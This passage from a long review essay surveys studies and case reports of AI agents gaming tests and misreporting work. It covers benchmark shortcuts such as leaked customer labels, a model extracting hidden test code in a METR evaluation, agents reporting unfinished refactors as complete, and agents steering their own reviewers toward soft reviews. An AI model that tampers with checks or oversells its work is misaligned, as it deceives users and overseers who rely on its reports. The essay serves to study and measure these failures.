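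*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcuts in the data instead. The agent builds a program that makes predictions from 50 numerical features, and can check its score on a public test set without limit. A second, hidden test set shows whether any improvement in that score is real.

One of the three tasks is roughly like predicting how much customers will spend, which depends partly on recorded features and partly on personal habits that the features don't capture. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can score well on the public test by looking up what each one spent before. This doesn't work on the hidden test, which has only new customers. Another task uses near-duplicate rows instead of repeat customers. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent can't expect to beat 50 per cent and should report that there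 is nothing to learn.

Each of the seven agents did 180 runs. In half of them, the prompt warned against leaked data, duplicates, overlapping customers (or other entities) and similar shortcuts. Two AI judges attributed the final solution's improvement to reward hacking 57.1 per cent of the time. A third judge, from a model family not under test, did so 59.5 per cent of the time.

| Agent | Hacking without the warning (%) | Hacking with it (%) |
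|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

With the warning, GPT-5.4 hacked much less often and Claude Sonnet slightly less often, but DeepSeek hacked more often. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge each experiment's validity as they logged it, but this made no difference.

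Kimi's low rate doesn't mean that it was more honest, because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, it hacked 46.8 per cent of the time. An agent that barely attempts the work has little opportunity to cheat, so a low cheating rate can be a result of slop and be mistaken for honesty.

It's debatable whether looking up a customer's past spending is cheating, since using a customer's history is normally good practice in real businesses. An agent that had received no warning could reasonably have thought it acceptable. That excuse is much weaker in the runs where the prompt named this shortcut, and the rate there was still 54 per cent. The agents also tended to know what they were doing. Six of the seven named the shortcut or questioned their own method in at least 88 per cent of the runs that both judges called hacking.

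Cheating rates are comparable only when the tasks, prompts and shortcuts are the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 9.5 per cent of runs in the text games, the third-lowest rate of 12 models, but in 69.4 per cent on BaitBench, the second-highest of seven. Perhaps models have learned to avoid cheats that are easy to recognise, such as opening a hidden answer file, but not those that look like ordinary data analysis, such as averaging a customer's past records.

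### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

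METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three ways of scoring these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts five long tasks, solves one honestly, fails one honestly and passes three by cheating. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if they are left out and 80 per cent if they count as successes. METR has few long tasks to steady the estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are expected to take a person 16 hours or more.

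Each method has a flaw. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and could inflate the estimate if models mostly cheat on tasks they can't solve.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol probably wasn't far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

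METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so overtly, because a developer who catches this would probably catch worse misbehaviour too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in measured cheating is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

### Passing the tests and being good enough

An agent can also pass the tests without cheating and still produce work that isn't good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 issues from open-source software projects and grades an agent's code with automated tests. On real projects, maintainers read each proposed change, or *pull request* (PR), and decide whether to merge it.

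METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench grades with maintainers' judgements. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68 per cent of those, so even expert judgement of real code is quite noisy. METR allowed for this by treating a 68 per cent merge rate as a score of 100, so an agent with a raw merge rate of 34 per cent would score 50.

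After this adjustment, the automated tests still scored the agents about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes broke other code or failed to fix the original problem, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers were lenient in one respect, because METR had asked them to ignore missing tests.

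The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't have written acceptable code, and expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The essay *Are LLMs not getting better?* found that a flat line predicted METR's merge rates better than a rising one and concluded that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. That is a lot to infer from five models, and the essay also mentions claims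 that models improved sharply after METR's data ended.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found an even larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes. They estimated that fixing the four passing attempts would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had taken to do such tasks from scratch.

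Inadequate documentation and formatting were about as common in the attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed. Only four attempts passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the tests measured very little besides whether the code worked. In terms of the multitask model, the tests left the other parts of the job ungraded.

Both comparisons start with tasks that already had tests, so they don't measure how well agents do the fuzzier work that benchmarks tend to leave out. Agents may well do worse on that work, because developers also prefer to train on tasks with a reliable score, and models have probably had less practice at anything else.

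One way to test agents on such work is to ask people to grade an agent's attempt at a job they have just finished themselves. An engineer might save a copy of the project and a note of the goal before starting, then let an agent try it from the same point. Having just done the work, the engineer could probably tell much faster than an outsider whether the agent's version would have been an adequate substitute. This suits software better than strategy memos, because even the person who wrote a memo may not know whether it was any good.

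### Why difficulty brings cheating on

The simplest explanation for more cheating on harder tasks is that honest work becomes less likely to earn a high score while the shortcut stays just as easy. In BaitBench, the hacking rate fell from 71 per cent with 100 rows of data to 48 per cent with 100,000, probably because more data made the honest pattern easier to find. The rate didn't fall on the task with repeat customers, where looking up the answer remained the easiest way to get a high score.

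On the coin-flip task, the judges found hacking in only 16 per cent of runs, even though honest success was impossible. This seems to point the other way, but the judges were lenient. They didn't count reading the forbidden labels and experimenting with them as hacking if the agent's final solution didn't depend on them.

In the speculative 2026 essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn asks why agents still cheat. Flawed training tasks can reward cheating directly, as the Anthropic experiment showed, but developers know this and have been repairing them. 1a3orn's main answer is that training environments probably simulate the user carelessly and inconsistently, so a model can't learn a general rule for when to tell the user it is stuck. The essay starts with the extreme case of an environment with no simulated user.

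Suppose an agent has run out of honest ideas for a task, and the program that grades it only runs tests. To use invented numbers, it finds a real solution in one of every 50 further attempts and fools the grader in one of every 20 tries. If it writes "I can't do this", it never scores. RL can then strengthen persistence or cheating, but not the admission. Repairing the grader removes the reward for cheating, but the agent still has no reason to stop, and a more capable agent will find smaller flaws in the grader.

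A developer might add training tasks that reward the agent for giving up when it discovers within minutes that the task is impossible, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. If no training task turns out to be impossible after hours of work, the agent may learn to admit defeat early in a task but never later. The essay argues that this could happen even to a model that, before RL, was willing to admit defeat late in a task, since training would never reward it for doing so.

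1a3orn treats this as one case of a wider problem. Many contractors build these environments, and they may well disagree about when an agent should ask a question, refuse or hand in something slightly different. An agent that can't find a consistent rule may just keep going. 1a3orn says they have no direct evidence about the simulated users, but thinks a small team with a fair sample of real training environments could find the cause within a month or two. Researchers without that access could still test part of the argument by varying how late in a task it becomes clear that the task is impossible.

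The essay's other explanation is something like desperation. Earlier work at Anthropic found internal activity resembling this emotion when a model repeatedly failed its tests, and linked it to cheating. RL works best on tasks that a model usually fails but sometimes solves, so a model may spend much of its training in this state. One reader objected that an intelligent agent should try unusual approaches when the normal ones fail, and that the problem is which approaches it is willing to try.

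Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for a related internal state. They had each of three models write stories about 50 ordinary jobs, such as tuning a piano, going either well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story as a "going badly" direction, whose strength they could measure while the model worked. As a check, they told the models that a fix had failed again, varying the number of failures so far and the length of the test run in seconds. The measure rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but not with the length of the test run.

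In the ten turns before Qwen first tampered with a test, the measure rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the total size of the model's internal activity. It hardly rose in runs without cheating. After the tampering it fell to nearly the level seen on solvable tasks, while in honest failures it stayed high. However, there was no fixed level at which cheating always began. In 73 per cent of the honest runs, the measure at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

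Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also changed the state directly. Subtracting the "going badly" direction from Qwen's activity cut cheating from 97 to 39 per cent on one impossible task, while subtracting a direction for desperation cut it only to 64 per cent. Adding the "going badly" direction raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent on another impossible task. Subtracting twice as much of the direction stopped the cheating completely, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then kept reporting that failed tests had passed, which is hardly better for the user. These interventions were about ten times as large as the state's natural rise, so the state probably explains only part of ordinary cheating.

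The pattern held only partly in the other two models:

- In Gemma-4-31B, the measure rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench. It didn't on a business task where the agent could copy a competitor's document, and changing the state there had no effect on cheating. The instructions left it unclear whether opening the document was allowed, and most of the runs that cheated did so after at most one rejection.
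- In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated, so it couldn't predict which runs would. Subtracting the direction still reduced cheating, from 18.7 to 4.0 per cent, but adding it didn't increase cheating.

The study is fairly good evidence that such a state contributes to cheating in Qwen, but it isn't good evidence that a single internal signal would warn of cheating in every model.

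If training on very hard tasks is to blame, developers could use easier ones. *We need to RL less* proposes tasks that a model solves within about four tries on average. Readers doubted that developers would accept the loss of capability. One had asked a Claude model how a video game feature worked. No website had the answer, so the model found and downloaded 84 megabytes of the game's decompiled code and worked it out from that. The same persistence makes agents useful, and the essay doesn't measure how much of it models would lose with easier training.

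### Hardening the verifier

Another response is to make cheating harder without changing the difficulty of the tasks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) began by telling three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five test suites. The models found ways to cheat on 22 per cent of the tasks. In one task, to write a script that checks the health of disks, an agent ignored the diagnostic data and relied on names such as "healthy_ssd".

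Their repair method first moves the verifier into a separate environment and copies only the agent's finished outputs there. A model then reads the verifier's code and tries to cheat, a fixer patches any hole the model finds, and the process repeats. The method accepts a patch only if it doesn't weaken the test, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task.

Zeng and colleagues used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for the repairs on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a suite of command-line jobs. They then measured how well the verifiers stood up to stronger models. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

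| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that passed (%) | Cheating attempts that succeeded (%) | Cheating attempts that succeeded with the verifier's code in view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Verifier separated | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

These agents were told to cheat, so the figures measure how easy cheating is, not how often agents would choose to. Hardening the verifiers removes most of the loopholes an agent could find without seeing the verifier, but far fewer of those it could find by reading the code. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested whether RL with hardened verifiers produces a more honest model.

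The method relies on recognising good work. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three checks on patches, cheating with the code in view fell further, to 57.5 per cent, but only 71.2 per cent of honest attempts passed. The verifier had become harder to fool partly because it was rejecting good solutions. The researchers could tell because the tasks came with solutions known to be correct. If the foundation hardened a rubric for its phone-ban review in the same way, it could see successful cheats disappear without noticing that the rubric was also rejecting good reviews.

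## Observations of AI systems at work

Researchers who plant a shortcut know what to look for, but in ordinary work a user may learn that a job went wrong only when something breaks. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described months of such work in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. It is best read as a case report, because it details what a few systems did for one experienced observer but doesn't measure how often they do it for other users.

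### Greenblatt's case report

Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two models from Anthropic, and he also drew on what other users had told him. His workload was unusual because many of his tasks were very difficult or hard to check, and often weren't ordinary software engineering. For the largest tasks, he let the models run unsupervised for long periods, with a planning agent that split up the job and started worker agents. He expects much less trouble when a user works closely with a model on typical programming.

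On these tasks the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They listed many completed steps, sometimes with check marks, but disclosed little about what was missing. They tended to skip the harder parts, especially when it wasn't immediately obvious whether those parts were there. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A"), it left out substantial parts of the project without reporting the omissions.

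Some omissions had nothing to do with difficulty. One agent ran a script to set up new development machines, got error messages, and reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines. Another agent built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one step. The agent presented a tidy sample without mentioning the flaw when asked to show some of the data, but named it immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

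The longest example is about a *refactor*, a restructuring of existing code. Greenblatt wanted a program to use asynchronous ("async") functions and to be interruptible at various points. Async functions let a program do other things while one operation waits.

1. Opus 4.5 wrote a plan that covered the changes and the testing, and made it fairly clear that the whole program should switch to async.
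2. It wrote async versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed, because the code they ran hadn't changed.
3. Its report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.
4. Greenblatt made a quick check and found that things didn't work. He asked how the code worked now, and the model still didn't mention the missing parts. When he asked whether it had actually carried out the refactor, it said that it hadn't.
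5. He told it explicitly to remove the old versions. It removed some of them, again without saying that it had stopped short, and he had to ask several more times before it finished.

Greenblatt suspects the tests were part of the problem. They called the old functions, and training may have penalized the model both for editing tests and for making them fail. Moving the tests to the new functions would also have exposed any faults in those functions. If he is right, a penalty meant to stop one kind of cheating taught the model to avoid a legitimate part of the job.

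Another user described the same pattern in the discussion below the post. Opus 4.6 would put a new function next to the old one, move some of the code over and report that the refactor was complete. The user had never seen it finish a refactor with more than about 100 places to change. A commenter quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had written a paper with Claude's help. Schwartz found that the model had adjusted parameters to make plots match. When he asked for an uncertainty band, it dropped the variations it considered too large and smoothed the curve. Reports like these make it unlikely that Greenblatt's set-up alone caused the trouble, but people who had no trouble have less reason to comment.

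### Overselling and barely trying

Greenblatt calls the overselling *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the model tries to look as if it has done well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks this comes from a patchwork of habits that did well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning, rather than from a plan to deceive. He mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during RL. If the grader is easily pleased, a model that quietly skips the part most likely to fail can outscore one that attempts it and visibly fails, so training would produce slop.

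His other complaint is that the models hardly seem to try on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual questions and writing. He thinks this has partly separate causes, but says much less about them. In a note on unfinished tasks, he suggests that a model may be lazy about work that a program couldn't grade during training. That would be closer to slop from ungraded work, though the model may just have had little practice.

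One aside comes closer than anything else in his post to comparing no grade with a flawed one. Some people had told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less than Claude but is also less competent at loosely specified tasks. He guesses that both differences may arise because Anthropic trained its models more on hard-to-grade tasks, which may have improved their work on such tasks overall but also made their behaviour more adversarial. If this guess, which rests on hearsay, is right, the flawed grades improved the models' work but made their reports about it less trustworthy.

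Some of the early stopping may be due to the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its window ran out. It may have learned in training that running over was risky. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and left tasks badly incomplete much less often, and Greenblatt credits most of that improvement to the larger window. But Opus 4.6 still tended to stop at 500,000 to 700,000 tokens out of a million, so the limit can't be the whole cause.

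### AI reviewers

Since the models usually admit their faults when asked, one remedy is to have another model ask. Greenblatt built such a system in stages. Written instructions to be thorough often failed. An exit checklist helped somewhat, and a separate reviewing agent helped more. But when the reviewer pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 sometimes cited time constraints that didn't exist. He then blocked the agent from stopping until it printed a statement that it had completed the whole checklist, but it sometimes printed the statement without having completed the checklist.

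His final set-up mostly fixed the problem of unfinished work, but it made output slower and more bloated. He estimates that, where the problems were worst, tailored measures solved about 80 per cent of one aspect and 50 per cent of another, and he doubts that a general-purpose fix would have done as well. How thorough the measures should be also depended on the model. A very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 less productive because the model spent too long on the steps.

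The reviewers were fairly reliable on simple cases, but they went wrong in several ways:

- Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a softer review.
- A persuasive write-up could convince a reviewer that the agent had achieved something when it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- Reviewers who had no instruction to look for cheating were much more likely to miss it.
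- Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress.

In one case, several agents had worked in parallel to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating, but the model didn't flag this, and he spent time having it tune the merged version before he found out. When he asked the model about it, he learned that it had already detected the cheating.

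He also noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project if the agents had already been using regular reviews to decide what to work on. Work shaped to satisfy one reviewer apparently also got past a slightly different one, so adding more copies of the same reviewer may help little.

Using another company's model as a reviewer may help, but it has drawbacks. One researcher in the discussion had Codex and Gemini criticise papers that Claude helped write, because they were harsher on Claude's prose than Claude was. Each round produced new objections but never a complete list, and many weren't real problems. A reviewer can also have an incentive to look thorough.

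### Slopolis and Hackistan

Greenblatt names several futures, which he calls caricatures. In *Slopolis*, even highly capable AI systems produce poor but good-looking work in areas where checking is hard or experts can't settle their disagreements, and the systems may not know that the work is poor. In *Hackistan*, they cheat blatantly and with growing sophistication, and people can often detect the cheating afterwards but struggle to get rid of it.

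At the beginning of 2025 he thought Hackistan might lie ahead. By April 2026 he considered Slopolis more likely around the time when AI systems fully take over AI research and development. He is partly extrapolating from his own experience. He also notes that current models do much of their reasoning in readable text and have no hidden long-term memory, which he thinks makes extreme but hard-to-detect hacking less likely and Slopolis slightly more likely. He expects that these features may change before AI research is fully automated, and he would then worry more about systems that deliberately hide their aims.

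Slop may also outlast cheating because it is harder to train away. Everyone can agree that an agent shouldn't copy an answer file. But if an agent lists a skipped experiment under "limitations", the omission could be an honest mistake, and a grader has to understand the project to tell whether it was.

His own observations are mixed. He saw much more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6 than from 4.5, though he had started giving the models more of the tasks that invite cheating. Two months later, METR found its highest cheating rate yet in GPT-5.6 Sol. He acknowledges that the two regimes can coexist, and they seem to be doing so for now.

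### What the models don't do

The most substantial objection in the discussion came from an employee of an AI company who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned". They accepted Greenblatt's examples and said the post had persuaded them that such behaviour was more common than they had thought, but that it left out the good news. A few years ago, it had seemed plausible that models this capable would pursue harmful goals across many settings, subvert their training and oversight, or strategically cover up mistakes. In the employee's view, current models do none of this and generally admit what they did when asked. Bad habits are easier to detect than a hidden plan, and they do harm mainly by making the models less useful.

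Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He had not seen Opus 4.5 or 4.6 seriously attempt a cover-up, although he wasn't confident that anyone would notice if a model did so very rarely. He was less sure that no model games its training, because some OpenAI models had reasoned fairly consistently about how to please the grader. The absence of scheming didn't surprise him much, since he thinks he would have put the chance of scheming in models at this level at only about 2 per cent. He had wrongly expected that companies wouldn't release models that obviously cheat, because he thought the cheating would be easy to train away.

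Another commenter doubted that the models own up so reliably, citing a case published by Anthropic in which its model Mythos Preview never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. The reply was that Anthropic had collected such cases from various versions of the model during its development, not necessarily the final one.

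If models usually answer honestly, asking them directly is a very easy way to check their work. The foundation could ask the model whether it had opened all sixty papers in the phone-ban review, and would quite possibly learn that it hadn't. The check would become less useful if developers began to grade the answer, since training could then favor the answer that scores well over the true one.

### Lack of ability or lack of effort

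One commenter in the discussion thought lack of ability could be a more serious problem than lack of effort, because users already notice when a model isn't trying. Greenblatt places current systems somewhere between the two.

Some of the anecdotes do suggest a lack of effort. The agent that built the faulty questions recognised the flaw as soon as he asked. One user often saw Opus 4.6 identify the right fix for a design problem, reject it as too much work and apply a patch instead. When the user insisted, the model made the proper fix, usually in less time than the patch had taken. Another user found that Claude did better after encouragement, such as being told that a failed test was useful information. This fits the finding that a "going badly" state makes one model more likely to cheat.

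Other cases are ambiguous. Greenblatt's agents avoided testing whether a whole program worked and wrote narrow tests they could be confident of passing. They may have learned to avoid failures, or they may just have had poor judgement about testing. He also thinks when a model replaces a difficult requirement with an easier one, it often hasn't understood that the result is useless.

Greenblatt wrote that if a human colleague behaved this way, he would consider them pathologically dishonest. A commenter questioned the comparison. A person who keeps making the same misleading claim after being corrected is dishonest, but a manager who sees a hundred new recruits each make it once would blame their training. A model that starts every session afresh is arguably more like the recruits. The user has to check the work either way, so the distinction matters mainly to whoever is trying to fix the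 model.

### The forecasts so far

Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that by April 2027 the behaviour he described would have greatly diminished, or at least would no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He estimated a chance of about 45 per cent that it would have virtually disappeared. Both figures assume tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He thought similar problems would very likely persist where experts often disagree and checking takes nearly as much work as doing the task.

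About halfway through that year, the news is mostly good. Opus 4.7 came out within days of the post, and Anthropic claimed in its announcement that the model improved on many of the same behaviours. One user confirmed that it was better at finishing the whole job. In June, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks. It rated Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8 on alignment and slightly behind Mythos Preview, but ahead of every other earlier Claude model. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. On a measure closer to Greenblatt's complaint, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6 per cent of the time, against 65.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, according to figures from the same card cited by Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog.

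Anthropic also claims that Claude Opus 5 is better at checking its own work. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the company advises developers to drop the checking instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these now make the model check too much. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reported that Fable 5 had "nailed every question" about a browser extension. But a browser extension is easy to try out, so this is weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

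These reports make the 70 per cent forecast look reasonable, but they can't settle whether it is right. Greenblatt also found the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reassuring before he had the experiences he describes. A developer that measures a fixed set of tasks will tend to see progress as its models improve, but the trouble he reports appears near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves as models improve. He also noted that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. For a fair test, somebody would need to push the new models as hard as he pushed the old ones.

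### More code, slightly more software

Usage data can come closer than case reports to showing whether poor work is common enough to matter across an industry, at least in software, where developers leave a public record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before and after they adopted AI tools. It matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a comparison developer from the same year might have been using AI unnoticed.

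The table gives the estimated percentage effect of each kind of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
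| Agents that work alone | 658 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 14 | not measured |

Together, the tools raised commits by about 180 per cent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Among the agents, Claude Code raised releases by 29 per cent, while the other two had an effect close to zero.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide that the program is ready. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and a shortage of one is hard to make up with more of the other. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete data, a standard version of such a function is

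Y = (0.75·X⁻³ + 0.25·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort and Y is the result, all relative to their levels before the tool. If effort stays the same, H is 1. A 228 per cent increase in code makes X equal to 3.28, so Y is 1.54, a gain of 54 per cent in files (the measured gain was 51). Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by only 59 per cent. Applying the formula at each later stage leaves a gain of about 9 per cent in releases, close to the measured 10. Agents did better than this at the middle stages, probably because they do some of the work there themselves.

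The falling percentages don't show that AI-written code is poor, because code that waits for a reviewer isn't necessarily slop. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure quality directly, so they looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of these apps failed to find even a modest audience. Eastwood summarises the result in *AI boosts worker productivity* by saying that downloads and reviews didn't keep pace with new releases. The data don't show whether the extra apps are worse or people need more time to discover them.

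The percentages average each developer's own change, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but total commits rise by only 11 per cent. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and 62 per cent among the most active quarter. The releases column leaves out everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, which is most of the sample. Using a different method, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

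A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems, but such trials are becoming hard to run. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI tools speed developers up and concluded that its new data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and losing them probably made the tools look less useful than they are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. And it couldn't reliably tell how long a task took when a developer ran several agents at once.

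### When checking falls to the recipient

AI also makes it easy to give someone a document that takes a long time to check. The head of an AI security company described one version of this in the discussion of Greenblatt's post. The company's agents look for security problems in customers' code, and when they can't find any, they tend to report something anyway. For example, they report that a service has no login when its designers never intended it to have one, or that a page loads Google's analytics script, which someone might one day compromise. These statements are true, but they don't describe a problem. A volunteer open-source maintainer who receives fifty such reports has to read them all to find out that they can be ignored.

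In offices, people use *workslop* to mean AI-assisted work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair it or do the thinking. A survey can measure how many employees believe they have received workslop, but not easily how much of it there is, because people may blame AI for an ordinary bad memo and fail to notice the most polished slop. Sellers of workplace training or coaching who run these surveys also stand to gain from a high figure.

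Surveys of managers have similar limits. *A 50-year-old economics law explains why AI tokenmaxxing was always going to fail* (Lopopolo, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88 per cent of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39 per cent reported any effect on overall earnings. The gap could mean that much of the output is worthless, that useful work hasn't yet changed the accounts, or that managers don't know what effect AI has had.

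### Paying attention to tokens

Some companies responded to this uncertainty by measuring use. They pushed employees to use as many tokens (the fragments of text in which AI companies count and bill usage) as possible, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, summed up the practice as "More tokens means more slop." Lopopolo describes internal leaderboards at Meta that ranked staff by token use, and says that people could climb such a ranking by running agents in circles, generating documentation that nobody reads, or asking a leading model what to have for lunch.

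Token use is an even worse proxy than the citation count in the phone-ban review, because an employee can use tokens without producing anything, while an author has to put the references in the document, where a reader might look at them. Lopopolo links the practice to *surrogation*, a term from accounting research for managers' tendency to start treating a measure as if it were the goal. This is most likely when the measure is concrete and the goal is abstract, and "AI transformation" is a very abstract goal.

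The leaderboards may have done some good at first, if they got reluctant employees to try a tool that turned out to be useful. Lopopolo gives no figures for how much use was wasted, and Palantir, which sells software on the promise of business results, has an interest in criticising companies that only count tokens. The research on surrogation suggests involving the people who do the work in setting the strategy, using several measures, and loosening the link between measures and rewards. The last of these amounts to grading more lightly, but a lighter grade on token use would still reward people for spending more.

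## Studies of elicitation: whether unused ability can be drawn out

Greenblatt suggested that a model may put little effort into work that no program could grade during its training. The arithmetic of a common training method makes this plausible even for a model that could do the work well.

### One group of answers, three judges

In *group-relative* RL, a model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's training signal depends on how it compares with the others:

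signal = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive signal makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a model writes four versions of the phone-ban review, with a true quality of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table gives the signal from an accurate judge, from one who gives every review full marks, and from one who scores by length. (The lengths are invented, and the worst review is the longest.)

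| True quality | Length in words | Accurate judge | Full marks for all | Scored by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | −1.34 | 0 | +1.60 |
| 4 | 500 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 6 | 400 | +0.45 | 0 | −1.07 |
| 8 | 600 | +1.34 | 0 | 0 |

The model learns nothing from the generous judge, so it becomes no more likely to write a review of quality 8, even though it has just written one. If these four reviews are typical, a user who asks for one review will get the best kind only a quarter of the time, and may conclude from a worse one that the model can't do better. The judge who scores by length pushes the model towards its worst review. This is plausible, since the rubric training that Mahmoud and colleagues studied coincided with longer answers and more false claims.

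Dividing by the spread can also give tiny differences in score large effects. If a judge gives three reviews 90 points and the fourth 91, the fourth gets a signal of +1.73, which is more than the accurate judge gave the best review. If the extra point was for a friendly tone, then tone alone determines the signal for that group. A grade that barely distinguishes between answers can therefore do as much damage as an obviously biased one.

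Rubrics can produce the same reversal. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for points that a judge gives an answer lacking the required information. An answer that omits something important can then receive a training signal at least as large as one that includes it.

### How often the grade is flat

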